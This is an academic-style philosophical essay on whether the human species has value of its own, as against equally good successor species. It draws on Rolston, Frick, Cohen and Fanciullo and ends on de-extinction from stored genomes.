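Sandler and Crane accept that species are individuals, but Styrofoam cups are individuals too, so the argument depends on the claim that species are alive. Johnson defines a living thing as a process that uses feedback to keep itself within a favourable range of states. An organism does this within limits set by its genes. A species has no such limits, because its gene pool can change in unpredictable ways, and it can overrun its ecosystem and survive. Johnson could loosen the definition until species qualified, but then it would be doubtful that everything alive has interests.

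It is also unclear what would be in a species' interest. Keeping its present character would not always be, because a species that never changed would die out when its environment changed. Sandler and Crane conclude that a species functions well if it has a large population, lasts a long time and adapts easily. Few people who hope for human survival are hoping for that. By this standard, Homo sapiens would be doing well in Hell on Earth, where every life is wretched, as long as people were numerous and fertile. It could also do well after the Stupid Virus, if people who had lost their reason kept having children.

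Even if Homo sapiens has interests, we need an argument that anyone should care about them. An oak may have interests too, but its owner can still ask whether she should care about them. Johnson appeals to character, saying that misanthropy and callousness are signs of poor moral health. This is plausible as a claim about how people should regard other people. But a nurse who is devoted to her patients is not misanthropic or callous if she does not care about the human lineage as such.

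Joel Feinberg argued in a 1974 essay that species have no right to exist, because only individuals with interests can have rights. Wienhues, Baard and colleagues report in *The ethics of species extinctions* that he thought we should protect endangered species, but that we owe this to future humans. Feinberg also says in his essay that if all of us freely chose to let our species die out, it would be a tragedy but would violate nobody's rights.

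Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, asked in 1986 where we should stop once we give moral weight to things without minds. If having needs were enough, a car would count because it needs oil. But Sober also saw that an ethics of individuals has trouble explaining why we should rescue one of the last animals of its kind before a similar animal from a common species. The intuition that we should do so supports defenders of species, regardless of their arguments about interests.

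Animal Ethics, an advocacy organization, says that nobody can wrong a species, because it is an abstract entity and has no experiences. A lineage is not abstract, but it has no experiences either. Rolston concedes that a species lacks sentience and self-awareness, but says that endangered species have a welfare of their own and that a species resists extinction by reproducing. Strictly, only organisms reproduce. Natural selection can spread a trait that helps the organisms carrying it even if the trait makes the species more likely to die out, so describing the lineage as defending itself is misleading.

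### The last man and the unit of life's history

A species without interests could still have final value, as a painting can. The best-known argument for this kind of value in nature comes from the Australian philosopher Richard Routley (later Sylvan). In *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, Routley (1973) imagines that the last man alive after the collapse of the world system destroys every living thing he can before he dies. We can suppose he does so painlessly. Under an ethics that counts only human interests, he does nothing wrong, because no other human is left to be affected. Yet most people think he acts wrongly. Routley concludes that traditional Western ethics is a form of human chauvinism.

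In this example, the man may wrong the individual animals and plants he destroys, so it does not test whether a species has value apart from its members. Suppose instead that he is about to burn one of two patches of wild flowers, each with a hundred flowers. One patch belongs to a common species, and the other contains the last of its kind. No animal depends on either, and whichever patch survives will spread over the same ground. Many people would want him to spare the rare flowers. Since the number of flowers is the same either way, now and later, these people seem to care about the species or the variety it adds.

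Some philosophers think the wrong lies in the man's character. John Passmore called the wanton destruction of species vandalism. Rolston answers that destroying a worthless thing is not wrong, so the charge of vandalism assumes that the species has some value. That is fair, though the value might lie in the beauty or intricacy of the flowers and not in their being a species. We also learn little about Homo sapiens from the example, because it takes our extinction for granted and we are asked to judge everything else.

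Rolston argues that a species matters more than a single plant, which only inherits a form of life, exemplifies it and hands it on. When a rhododendron dies, another takes its place, and the species needs this turnover to last. But the extinction of *Rhododendron chapmanii*, an endangered shrub of the southeastern United States, would permanently end a history of many millennia. Rolston calls such an extinction superkilling. He accepts that the duty to preserve a species can give way to other duties, for example when the species causes disease.

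But Rolston values the process that produces species at least as much as the species themselves. He regards natural extinction as normal turnover, because other species replace the lost one. Extinction caused by humans is more like murder, he says, because it typically ends a line without replacing it. By this standard, a nuclear war that killed us all would be a disaster, but it would be no disaster if Homo sapiens gradually turned into another species or gave way to a competitor in the ordinary course of evolution. Rolston's argument therefore gives us a reason to prevent some kinds of human extinction, but the reason is that life's history should continue, which it could do without us.

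Other philosophers appeal to rarity or to history. Rolston denies that rarity is valuable as such, since we are glad that some diseases are rare. Every species is one of a kind, so only its members can be rare, and with eight billion people alive, humans are not rare. History looks more promising. *Nature's Beauty Is Historical* (Blog of the APA, 2023) discusses the Franklin tree, which had vanished from its native range by the early nineteenth century. The botanist William Bartram had collected seeds, and as far as anyone knows, every Franklin tree alive today descends from them. The essay argues that this history is itself a reason to protect the remaining trees. A tree of another species could be just as beautiful but would lack that history.

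### Objections from individuals and from boundaries

Robert Elliot's *Why Preserve Species?* (1980) concerns whether preserving a species has any value beyond its consequences for the species' members. Lilly-Marlene Russow argued in 1981 that the value we seem to find in species belongs to individuals. In her view, we admire the grace of individual tigers, not of the species *Panthera tigris*, and rare animals move us more because we have fewer chances to see them. Lecture slides from Manchester University in Indiana list her test cases, including orioles and laboratory rats, which are meant to show that species diversity alone is not what matters.

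Jay Odenbaugh and Levi Tenen reply to her in *Appreciating the Forest from the Trees* (2023), on the Blog of the APA. Wolverines are elusive but not endangered. A member of an endangered species would still seem special even if we were just as likely to see it as a wolverine, so the chance of seeing it cannot fully explain why it seems special. They also argue that groups can be beautiful, such as a flock of starlings wheeling across the sky. A species can be beautiful even though nobody can see all of it at once, just as the moon is beautiful though nobody can see its whole surface at once. On their account, we appreciate a species by watching its members court, feed and raise their young as parts of a larger whole.

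This is a good answer to the claim that only individuals can be beautiful, but it gives less support to the value of species that hardly anyone admires. *Endangered Species and Intrinsic Value*, a review of a 2016 book by Ian Smith, discusses a chub, a Colorado River fish that is no use to people and quite ugly. If the chub has final value, that value must come from something other than beauty. Beauty also gives us no reason to prefer Homo sapiens to its successors. Human courtship and family life may be well worth watching, but successors would have relationships of their own, which the alien astronomer might find just as beautiful.

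The philosopher Catia Faria objects to species value because it could justify harming sentient individuals. Lions lived across southern Europe until people wiped them out there around AD 80 to 100 to protect themselves and their livestock. If species have final value, Faria says, this was in one way a loss. If that value is great enough, we ought to bring the lions back even if they do terrible harm to people, which hardly anyone accepts. If it is smaller, human well-being outweighs it, but we still have some reason to bring them back, even if doing so would benefit no sentient being. She finds this odd too. She also says that conservationists are killing hybrid wolves in Spain and Portugal to preserve the Iberian wolf, and that the hybrids' interests outweigh any value in keeping the wolf pure.

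A commenter on her post saw nothing odd in having a reason that other reasons massively outweigh, and Faria conceded that they might have different intuitions. The commenter seems right about the logic. We should not let a child die to save a painting, but that does not make the painting worthless. The lion is also a weak example, because Faria describes its extinction only in Europe, and the species survived elsewhere. Her argument does show that species value is credible only if it is modest. Someone who thinks it could justify great sacrifices for Homo sapiens would also need to consider whether it could justify them for the lion species.

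Faria also argues that extinction does no harm to anyone beyond the harm done by the deaths that bring it about. The last animal loses no more by dying than each of the million before it. According to an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), the most compelling reason for concern is likewise the harm that individual animals suffer while their species declines. The same reasoning applies to humans. The last human being might be very lonely, but that would be a misfortune for her as an individual, and she could be equally lonely if other humans were alive somewhere out of reach.

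Species boundaries cause a further problem. Rolston mentions two rare mallows, one in Illinois and one in Virginia, which some botanists count as two species and others as one. If each species has its own final value, losing the Virginia plants destroys a whole bearer of value on the first classification and only part of one on the second, although the plants are the same. The defender could say that value depends on how distinct a lineage is, whatever rank botanists give it. This is more sensible, but then the value no longer belongs to species as such. Isolated populations would have some of it, and so would larger branches of the tree of life. A branch containing both Homo sapiens and its descendant species would survive if those descendants did.

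### Sandler's account

Ronald Sandler, who joined Crane in criticizing Johnson, later wrote *The Ethics of Species* (2012). The book distinguishes objective final value, which a thing has whether or not anyone values it, from subjective final value, which depends on people valuing the thing for its own sake. Sandler denies that species have objective final value, whether based on interests or on natural history, though he thinks every living individual has worth of its own. Some species have subjective final value, because people prefer that they exist or because caring about them is part of a person's deepest commitments. Most species have little subjective final value, since few people have heard of them.

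The environmental writer Emma Marris takes a similar position. According to Undark, she finds it hard to justify the claim that a species has final value beyond the animals in it. But she admits she is deeply drawn to biodiversity, and she thinks human passion can be reason enough to protect a rare species.

Homo sapiens could certainly have subjective final value, since many people care whether it survives. But this value will not give the alien astronomer a reason unless she comes to care as well. It also gives the species no advantage if people care about humanity in some other sense, such as human culture. Sandler (2012) concludes that the boundaries of Homo sapiens have no unique or special ethical significance, either for moral status or for whether we may modify human beings. In *Homo sapiens in particular*, the chapter on our own species, he allows that people's attachment to the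 purity of other species has some bearing on policy.

### The dilemma for Homo sapiens

Suppose Sandler is wrong and species do have objective final value. Then either all species have it equally, or some have more than others.

If all species have this value equally, Homo sapiens has one share among millions. A widely cited 2011 estimate by Camilo Mora and colleagues puts the number of species at about 8.7 million, not counting bacteria and other organisms whose cells lack a nucleus. Other estimates differ greatly, but our share is tiny on all of them. Equal value could even count in favour of our extinction. Rolston wrote in 1995 that about 20 per cent of all species might disappear within a few decades if trends continued, and he blamed human activity. On Mora's figure, that would be about 1.7 million species. Even if the true loss were a thousand times smaller, our extinction could save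 more than a thousand species while removing only one, provided that whatever killed us didn't kill them too.

Human extinction that killed eight billion people would be far worse than the loss of many beetle species, because of the deaths. To isolate the value of the species itself, we have to compare a human future with one in which nonhuman successors live equally good lives. If species count equally, the second future has lost one species in 8.7 million, and it would be better in this respect if the successors drove fewer other species to extinction than we would have.

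Most philosophers who value species do not think all species are equal. Schmidtz argues in *Are All Species Equal?* that other species command our respect, but not equal respect. Anderson's *Species Equality and the Foundations of Moral Theory* (1993) offers a framework of intrinsic values in which members of one species can be superior, in one sense, to members of another. Rolston says the strength of our duties to species varies with their "levels of development". He also claims that all ethicists agree that Homo sapiens ought to exist. This overstates the agreement, because Singer's reasons for preventing extinction do not depend on the species.

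Rolston sets our species apart as the only moral species, the one in which mind has flowered and morals have emerged. But another species could have minds and morals too. It would then have the same extra value as ours, and if it replaced us, the world would lose only the small value that a species of mallow or beetle has. So the species-value claim seems to make our extinction either a very small loss or one that the right successors could make up for.

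### Ways out of the dilemma

A defender who appeals to our unique history has to say that it is special because of what happened in it, since each of the other 8.7 million species has a unique history too. She might say, for instance, that Homo sapiens built cities and discovered evolution. Then personhood again explains the difference between our species and the others, as it did when Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu tried to base partiality on shared history. But she can add that later persons cannot acquire this history merely by being as clever and as good as we were. The Franklin tree shows how a particular past can be a reason to protect whatever carries it on.

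This is the most promising answer, though it may not support the conclusion she wants. The Franklin tree now lives only in gardens and arboreta, and a few trees are enough to carry on its history. If history were our only reason for preserving Homo sapiens, a few thousand humans on a pleasant island might be enough, with successors everywhere else. Successors who descended from us, or who took up our languages and unfinished work, would also carry on much of our history.

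Value might also depend on species and capacities in combination. Homo sapiens without reason would then have little value, and reason in another species would have some, but reason in Homo sapiens would be worth more than the sum of the two. This view is logically consistent. Kagan coined the term "additive fallacy" for the assumption that a factor must make the same difference in every setting. So even if we saw little value in the survival of Homo sapiens after the Stupid Virus, the species might still add value when its members can reason.

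We can usually explain why two things are worth more in combination. A key is worth more with its lock because it can then open something. It is much harder to say why reason should be worth more in our lineage than it was in the Neanderthals'. If reason adds value to any species that has it, a successor species would have the same added value. Successors who did not form a biological species would lack it, but that is an argument for species in general, not for ours. If each species should value reason most in its own members, the view is a form of partiality and gives the astronomer no reason to regret our extinction.

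The defender could also say that Homo sapiens is simply special, and that explanations have to stop somewhere. Some philosophers have tried to make human privilege unchallengeable by building it into the definitions of words such as "moral" and "value". Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, reply that we understood these words before anyone offered the definitions, that ordinary usage does not restrict them in this way, and that we can reject a definition as we can reject any other claim. The defender would do better to present the special value of Homo sapiens as an intuition, as Kagan's speciesist does. But nearly every member of Homo sapiens we have met is also a person, so in ordinary life we cannot tell whether we are responding to their species or their personhood.

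Biologists sometimes find that what they took for one species is really two, which look alike but do not interbreed. Suppose they found this out about us, and the naming rules assigned "Homo sapiens" to the smaller group. Someone who believed that Homo sapiens had special value would have to tell the larger group that their survival had never had that value. She would more likely say that both groups had it, but then it would not be the value of a biological species.

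## Whether humanity has a value that no substitute could carry

So far, whenever a capacity such as reason explained why Homo sapiens is valuable, successors with the same capacity turned out to be equally valuable. But people think some valuable things can't be replaced in this way. A woman may love a painting for its colour and composition and still refuse to exchange it for another that is just as good in both respects. If humanity is valuable in the way the painting is, our disappearance would be a loss even if our successors matched us in every respect.

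### Frick on additional lives and final value

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two answers to why we should keep humanity going. The first, which he calls the argument from additional lives, runs roughly as follows.

1. Other things being equal, an additional life worth living makes the world better.
2. The longer humanity survives, the more such lives there will be.
3. So, other things being equal, the world is better if humanity survives longer, and we have moral reason to ensure that it does.

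Jonathan Glover, Gregory Kavka and Derek Parfit gave early versions of this argument, and the Toba example that Beckstead, Singer and Wage use depends on the same idea. The argument gives no reason to prefer humans, because successors would have lives worth living too.

Frick rejects the first premise. He defends the intuition of neutrality, that creating a person whose well-being falls within a wide range makes the world neither better nor worse. On his account, well-being has value on condition that someone exists to have it. We have reason to make sure that whoever exists lives well, but no reason to create people to increase well-being. The condition does not specify who exists. If one more person will exist in any case, it is better for that to be someone with a welfare of 5 than someone else with a welfare of 3. The same reasoning would favour successors over an equal number of humans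 if the successors would live better.

The philosopher John Broome objects that neutrality is "greedy", meaning that a neutral addition can cancel out a real loss. Suppose Ann exists alone with a welfare of 5, and adding Ben with a welfare of 1 is neutral. A world in which Ann and Ben both have 4 is better than one in which Ann has 5 and Ben has 1, since the same two people have more welfare in total and share it equally. If the world with two 4s were worse than Ann living alone, the world with Ben at 1 would be worse still, and adding him would not have been neutral. So the world with two 4s is not worse than Ann living alone, even though Ann has lost welfare and Ben's existence was supposed to count neither way.

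Frick denies that neutrality has to avoid this result. He thinks the neutral options are on a par, Ruth Chang's term for things that are comparable although neither is better and they are not exactly equal. If a career in law and a career in music are on a par, a slightly lower salary in one need not make it the worse choice. Frick does not claim that adding people is always neutral. The argument from additional lives fails if it often is. But by rejecting that argument, he gives up the usual explanation of why extinction would be so bad, so he needs another.

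Frick proposes instead that humanity has final value and that the right response is to preserve humanity. A person who values the Welsh language tries to keep it alive, and doesn't think inventing two new languages would do as well. Frick qualifies this in a footnote to *On the survival of humanity*, following Christine Korsgaard. Some valuable things, such as a concert, are supposed to end, so we should savour them, whereas we should cherish things that can last if we look after them. He takes no position on how strong our reasons to preserve humanity are.

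Frick grounds this value in capacities that include complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, the making and appreciation of art, music and science, and a sense of history. Another species could have all of them. Even if a sense of history means a sense of our history in particular, heirs could acquire it by learning that history. Frick also cites Rolston for the claim that the human species and other species have intrinsic value, but Rolston's case covers mallows and beetles, which have none of the listed capacities. So neither the capacities nor Rolston's case applies only to Homo sapiens. To show that successors with the same capacities would be no substitute, Frick needs a principle about how we should treat valuable things that already exist.

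### Cohen's bias in favour of existing value

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen supplied such a principle in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), where he defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something of greater value. Cohen was a Marxist, and this conservatism concerns valuable things of any kind, not the politics of the right. He says that besides valuing something for the amount or type of value in it, a person can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to her. He also discusses, more briefly, the idea that we must accept some things as given and should not try to shape everything.

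Valuing something because of its relation to oneself is a form of partiality. Particular valuing does not depend on such a relation, so an alien astronomer could value humanity in this way after studying us from a great distance. She would only have to deny that we are interchangeable with whatever else has the qualities that make us valuable. She could still accept that those qualities are reason and morality, and that our successors are no worse than we are. This is why Cohen's principle, if it is sound, gives the best argument that something would be lost even if equal successors replaced us. Williams's loyalty gives the astronomer no reason to regret our replacement, and the value of a species as such is either very small or something the successors would have too.

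Cohen claims that we have reason not to make the exchange, but the principle does not imply that the successors' world would be worse overall. If the successors are as valuable as we are, their world may contain as much value as ours. Once they exist, the same principle would protect them, as existing valuable things, from anyone who wanted to destroy them and bring humans back.

Cohen does not regard the bias as absolute (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Finding Oneself in the Other*). *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007) quotes an earlier version of Cohen's paper, in which he asks readers not to expect him to say how much weight the bias should have against other considerations. That leaves open how much better the successors' lives would have to be before we should prefer their future.

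### A painting and a species

Suppose a museum owns a fine old painting, and an artist could paint an equally good picture, but only over the old one. Most people would tell her to leave it alone, and many would say the same if the new picture would be slightly better. They would probably accept the loss if destroying the old painting were the only way to get fifty new ones as good. So the bias toward keeping valuable things that already exist seems real but limited.

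Part of this reluctance comes from affection for a familiar picture and from what historians could still learn from it. But painting over it would still seem a pity if workmen had just found it behind a wall and historians had already recorded everything about it. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three explanations of such intuitions: existential, attitudinal and object-affecting conservatism. He raises problems for the first two and suggests that the third can solve them. If the explanation lies in how our acts affect particular objects, the old painting loses something when the artist covers it, while a picture that nobody ever paints loses nothing. To apply this to Homo sapiens, we would have to say what it is for a species to lose something, and Johnson had great difficulty saying what is good for a species.

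Unlike a painting, which lasts by staying much as it is, a species lasts only because new members replace the old ones. Almost everyone alive today will be dead in a hundred years, whatever we do. If the valuable things are individual humans, Cohen's principle gives us reason to keep them alive as long as we can, but no reason to have children, because a baby would be a new valuable thing, not an existing one to preserve.

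The principle therefore has to apply to something that survives a change of members, as an orchestra does. The Vienna Philharmonic dates from 1842, and its founding players are long dead. Someone who cherishes the orchestra has reason to want it to recruit new players. Likewise, someone who cherishes humanity has a reason to want there to be children, and loyalty to living people could not give her that reason.

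But an orchestra can also recruit new kinds of player. The Vienna Philharmonic had no permanent female members until 1997, and nobody thinks that admitting women made it a different orchestra. If we should cherish a community that passes on languages, arts and sciences, then successors we brought up in that community would be joining it, and humanity in this sense would not have ended. They would be outsiders, however much they learned from us, if we should cherish a biological lineage instead. Cohen's principle does not settle which we should cherish. Most of the capacities on Frick's list support the community view, because people learn languages, arts and sciences from one another.

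A defender of Homo sapiens might say that we should cherish both together, a human community made up of human beings. That is close to how Finneron-Burns defines humanity. On this view, something would be lost if we had nonhuman heirs, even if they kept up everything we had taught them. The loss might be like an orchestra's switch from gut strings to steel. Some listeners would miss the old sound very much, but few would say that the orchestra might as well have disbanded. The loss would be greater if we died out and unrelated successors later arrived from elsewhere, because they would continue neither the lineage nor the community, even if they were as good as us in every way.

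### The chain of generations and the sacrifices of the dead

Samuel Scheffler and the co-authors Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard have given other reasons to keep humanity going that do not reduce to the welfare of future people. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, groups their views with Frick's as "additional value views". He argues instead for the welfare aggregation view, on which the value of humanity's future is just the total welfare of the lives in it.

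In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler offers several reasons for concern about the future that depend on our attachments. Fanciullo also finds in the book a reason that derives from the value of humanity itself, independently of those attachments. It is a reason to keep "the chain of human generations" going without end, in conditions where people can flourish. Read literally, this excludes non-human heirs, but a generation belongs to a chain because of what it receives from the one before and hands on to the next. Adopted children belong to the next generation of a family as much as biological children do. Non-human persons raised by humans could likewise continue the chain, though strangers who found the Earth empty could not. Anyone who insists that every generation must be human needs a reason to care about species as well as the connection between generations.

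Kaczmarek and Beard (2020) argue that if we let humanity end, we wrong the many people who made grave sacrifices for future generations and for the long-term future of the species. Those sacrifices, they claim, are worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. Fanciullo finds Finneron-Burns's 2022 critique of this argument convincing. One difficulty is that many of these sacrifices have already benefited later generations. If a doctor died in 1900 while developing a vaccine that saved lives over several generations, her death would not become pointless if there were no people in the year 3000.

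Whether non-human heirs would make such a sacrifice worthwhile depends on what the person was trying to achieve. If the doctor wanted to free people from the disease, successors who cannot catch it do not benefit from her work, but they do not undo the good it did for others. An astronomer who gave up her health to map the stars might be delighted that anyone was still using the map. A patriot who died so that his own people would endure might feel that non-human heirs did not fulfil that purpose. Few people have died for Homo sapiens as opposed to some other species, because until now nobody has had to choose. If we owe the dead anything here, it is presumably to continue what they cared about, and heirs who benefited from their work and valued it could often do that as well as humans could.

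### Fanciullo's series of futures

Fanciullo's objection to all these views is that nobody can say how much the additional value is worth when it conflicts with welfare. He describes populations that continue indefinitely, but the argument is easier to follow with exactly 1,000 future lives. Let each life be either barely worth living, with a welfare of +*e*, or barely not worth living, with a welfare of −*e*. If *g* lives are good, *b* lives are bad and humanity's continued existence adds a value of *V*, the future is better than extinction when

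*V* + (*g* − *b*)*e* > 0

On the welfare aggregation view, *V* is zero. The objection then goes as follows.

1. Extinction is better than a future in which every life is miserable. Defenders of additional value should accept this, unless they think that humanity's existence outweighs any amount of suffering.
2. They should presumably also say that extinction is better than a future in which all 1,000 lives are barely not worth living.
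3. A future in which all 1,000 lives are barely worth living is better than extinction.
4. We can get from the good future to the bad one by changing a single life at a time. Somewhere in this series, the futures stop being better than extinction. On the welfare aggregation view, this happens when 500 lives are good and 500 are bad.
5. Take the next future, with 499 good lives and 501 bad ones. If it is not better than extinction, *V* is at most 2*e*, which is the difference between one life that is barely worth living and one that is barely not. That is far less than defenders of humanity's final value have in mind.
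6. If this future is better than extinction, the change must come later in the series. Defenders then have to say where, and any answer seems arbitrary.

A defender could appeal to what Parfit called imprecise equality, which is much like Chang's parity. Neither Einstein nor Bach, for example, was the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal either, since one more paper by Einstein would not have put him ahead. Perhaps extinction and the future with 499 good lives are also imprecisely equal. Fanciullo answers that some future in the series must still be the first that is worse than extinction, and the defender cannot say which. The only principled candidate Fanciullo can think of is the last, where no good lives remain. But it is hard to believe that one life that is barely worth living, among 999 that are not, could prevent a future from being worse than extinction.

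Fanciullo accepts that the boundary may exist even if we cannot find it, so he claims only that our inability to find it should make us suspicious of additional value views, not that it refutes them. Even this may be too strong. The same uncertainty arises whenever we believe in more than one kind of value. Nobody can say how many broken legs would be worth accepting to save the Parthenon, yet this does not make us doubt that the Parthenon is valuable for its own sake.

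The objection also has little force in the replacement comparison, which sets a human future against an equally good future of non-human persons. If humans and their successors would have equal welfare, a *V* that belonged only to the human future would make that future better, however small *V* was. The size of *V* matters when the successors would live better. If *V* is only 2*e*, any welfare advantage greater than 2*e* would outweigh it.

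### Conditional value and rational activity

Fanciullo later revised his assessment in *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), which distinguishes outright value views from conditional ones. He now thinks the recent attacks create problems for outright views, but that many conditional views can avoid them entirely. Suppose humanity's existence is worth 300*e*, but only if total welfare is not negative. The future with 499 good lives is then worse than extinction because the condition fails, but this doesn't show that *V* is small when the condition holds.

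In this simple version, changing one life can destroy a value worth 300*e*, which is strange. A defender could avoid the sudden drop by letting the value grow gradually as people's lives improve. Fanciullo notes that different versions have different advantages and disadvantages, and that conditional views still face a challenge. These views fit what Frick and Scheffler say, since both want humanity to flourish and not merely to persist. But a condition about welfare doesn't favour humans over successors, because successors could meet it too.

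Another proposal places the value in rational activity. Owen Clifton examines it in *Does the Value of Rational Activity Explain the Badness of Human Extinction?* (2025). He begins with two common complaints about the utilitarian view. The first is that we seem to have reason to make existing people happy, but not to create new people because they would be happy. The second is that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, so the view does not explain why postponing extinction matters so much if the future would be utopian but not if it would be dystopian.

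The alternative is that postponing extinction matters because it keeps rational activity going. Clifton regretfully concludes that this view faces similar and more robust objections. One is that we have reason to make existing people rational, for example by teaching a child, but no reason to create new rational people. If he is right, rational activity doesn't explain why extinction is bad. Even if he is wrong, this explanation gives us no more reason to preserve humans than to preserve successors who reason.

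Frick can answer Clifton's objection in a way that a defender of rational activity cannot. He holds that we should preserve a particular thing, humanity, and having children happens to be the only way to do so. He therefore doesn't have to say that we should create rational beings so that the world contains more reason. But the objection fails against this part of his view only if he treats rational activity as what makes humanity worth preserving, not as a good to produce for its own sake.

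### Whether extinction would wrong anyone

Even if humanity has a value that no substitute could carry, that does not settle whether letting it end would wrong anyone. Finneron-Burns considered this question in a 2017 paper on contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed. On this theory, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object to a principle, and they must object on the basis of what it would mean for them.

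She examines four reasons for thinking extinction wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and bring psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. People who never exist have no complaint about not existing, and the loss of rational life or of a species gives someone a complaint only if it affects her own life.

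On this account, killing everyone in a nuclear war would plainly be wrong, and it would be no less wrong if equal successors arrived afterwards. If everyone freely chose to have no children, and nobody suffered by it, no one would have a complaint. Successors could matter to the last humans by sparing them some distress, for example by caring for them in old age or continuing their work.

Frick can accept all this, because Scanlon's theory concerns what we owe to one another, and Scanlon allows that there are other values. A man who burns a masterpiece that nobody owns and nobody else would ever have seen wrongs no one, but he still fails to treat it as it deserves. Frick could say the same of a generation that carelessly let humanity end.

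## Whether recreating humans from stored genomes would undo extinction

If someone could later recreate humans from stored genomes, extinction might be only an interruption, and a generation that carelessly let humanity end might use this as an excuse. To test this idea, suppose that the last human dies in 2200. In 2700, machines we left behind build embryos from stored genome data, bring them to term and raise the children, who grow up healthy and have children of their own. The machines are not persons, so for 500 years nobody on Earth can think about the past or the future.

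If these children belong to Homo sapiens, the species did not undergo what Émile Torres calls terminal extinction, in which it dies out and never returns. Whether their arrival made up for what was lost in 2200 would be a separate question.

### The genome on the crystal

University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on ‘everlasting’ memory crystal* (2024) describes a small disc, as durable as quartz, that already holds a full human genome. The scientists sequenced each of the roughly three billion letters 150 times, then wrote the genome onto the disc with lasers. They expect the disc to last for billions of years, and it is kept in an archive in an Austrian salt cave. Because the finder might be another species or a machine, a visual key on the disc shows the four bases of DNA, the double helix, and how genes fit into a chromosome that someone could put into a cell.

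Peter Kazansky's team at the University of Southampton hopes that the crystal could serve as a blueprint for bringing humanity back, if science allows. The university acknowledges that nobody can yet make a human, an animal or a plant from genetic information alone. Its example of progress is a synthetic bacterium from 2010, but Kazansky says that such work puts manufactured genetic material into an existing cell. In 2700 there would be no human cells to receive that material.

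DNA itself does not last nearly as long. Odenbaugh (2023), in *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction*, notes that nobody can recover information from it after about 1.5 million years, even in the best conditions. This limit does not apply to a genome that has already been sequenced and copied onto a crystal.

Kazansky goes further in Smithsonian Magazine's *In Case Humans Go Extinct, This Memory Crystal Will Store Our Genome*, where he speaks of reconstructing "a person" from genetic information and calls this a form of information immortality. According to Technology Networks' *5D Memory Crystal Could Preserve Human DNA for Billions of Years*, the disc contains his own DNA along with data from the public reference genome. But a boy grown from Kazansky's genome would be an identical twin born much later, with none of his memories, and nobody thinks that a man survives his death because his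 twin is alive. One man's clones would not make a population either, so we will assume that the store in our example holds the genomes of many thousands of people.

### What a genome leaves out

Animals inherit more than a DNA sequence. *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction* (Slater and Clatterbuck 2018) lists chemical marks on the DNA, the separate DNA of the mitochondria (which supply a cell with energy), the microbes a mother passes on, and training. Plans to clone mammoths usually rely on elephants for the egg and the womb, so the calf would have an elephant's mitochondria and be a chimera of a sort. Our machines would have to use another ape's egg and womb or manufacture substitutes.

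Slater and Clatterbuck don't think these gaps rule out de-extinction, the revival of an extinct species. An elephant raised in a zoo is still an elephant, even though it doesn't behave like a wild one. They add that people who planned a revival in advance might preserve much of the missing information. The last humans could store mitochondrial sequences and samples of gut bacteria along with the genomes.

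Upbringing matters more for us than for most animals. No genome contains a language. If the machines fed a girl and kept her warm but never spoke to her, she would belong to Homo sapiens as surely as the zoo elephant belongs to its species, but she might never learn to reason or to think about her own future. Unless the machines raised the children well, they could therefore restore the species without restoring persons.

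### Whether the children would be Homo sapiens

If a species is a kind, like gold, then children created from stored genomes are human, because they have the right properties. But relatively few people now think species are kinds in this traditional sense.

If a species is a lineage, the break in descent may end it permanently. In a 1983 passage that Slater and Clatterbuck quote, Hull says that a species, once extinct, can never come into existence again. He was describing how evolutionary biologists think about species, not predicting what technology could do. Ghiselin compared species with organisms, which do not come back after they die. TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* applies the view to humans and says that if all humans were extinguished next year, "they could never arise again".

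Hull argues that nothing reproduces at a distance, so a species must form an unbroken sequence in space and time. Slater and Clatterbuck reply that this is how species normally continue, and that the dispute is about whether they could continue in an abnormal way. Individuals in general can have gaps in their existence. For example, a watch that a repairer takes apart and puts back together is the same watch. Every species eventually replaces all its members, so a species can't depend on getting the same parts back to continue. This answers the objection that the parts of the watch were on the bench all along, whereas the people who made up Homo sapiens are dead.

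Slater and Clatterbuck consider what must connect the later population to the earlier one. It isn't enough that the later animals would have been different if the earlier ones had been. Elephants that engineers redesigned after pictures of mammoths would meet that condition, but they would arguably not be mammoths. Requiring some piece of matter to survive would be too strict, because no DNA molecule has to last from the beginning of an ordinary species to its end. A chain of copying events is a more promising test. The children of 2700 pass it, since a sequencer copied DNA from living people into data and the machines copied the data back into DNA.

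A gap of five centuries need not break such a link. Researchers have grown fertile plants from fruit tissue that had lain in the Siberian permafrost for 30,000 years. Slater and Clatterbuck think that if disease wiped out every potato and someone grew new ones from stored seed a thousand years later, they would still be potatoes. Technical help does not seem to break a lineage either, since a gorilla conceived by in vitro fertilization is still a gorilla. But the plants are a better precedent for frozen embryos than for data stored in a crystal, because seeds and frozen tissue preserve an organism's own cells.

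The philosopher Julien Delord doubts that the idea of bringing back a species makes sense. He discusses the apparent paradox of resurrection in *The nature of extinction* (2007) and states it more sharply in a 2014 chapter that Slater and Clatterbuck quote.

1. A species is either a product of evolution, meaning organisms of a certain sort, or an evolutionary process.
2. If it is a product, new organisms of that sort show that there was only a gap between two organisms, not a real extinction, so nothing has come back from extinction.
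3. If it is a process, the process ended with the last death, and the new organisms belong to a different process, namely that of the species that bears them.
4. Either way, no species returns from extinction.

In our example, the children are either humans whose species was never definitively extinct or newcomers who only resemble us. Slater and Clatterbuck accept the first description and see no paradox in it. They call a species extinct when it has no living members, so ours was extinct from 2200 to 2700. Because this definition does not require extinction to be permanent, whether it can end is an empirical question.

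Delord also says that a clone of Hitler would not be Hitler, because genes and environment both shape a person. Likewise, Delord says, a recreated species would differ from the original because its ecological environment would be different. Slater and Clatterbuck point out that the clone would presumably still be human. Reviving a species requires new members, but they don't have to be the same individuals as the old ones.

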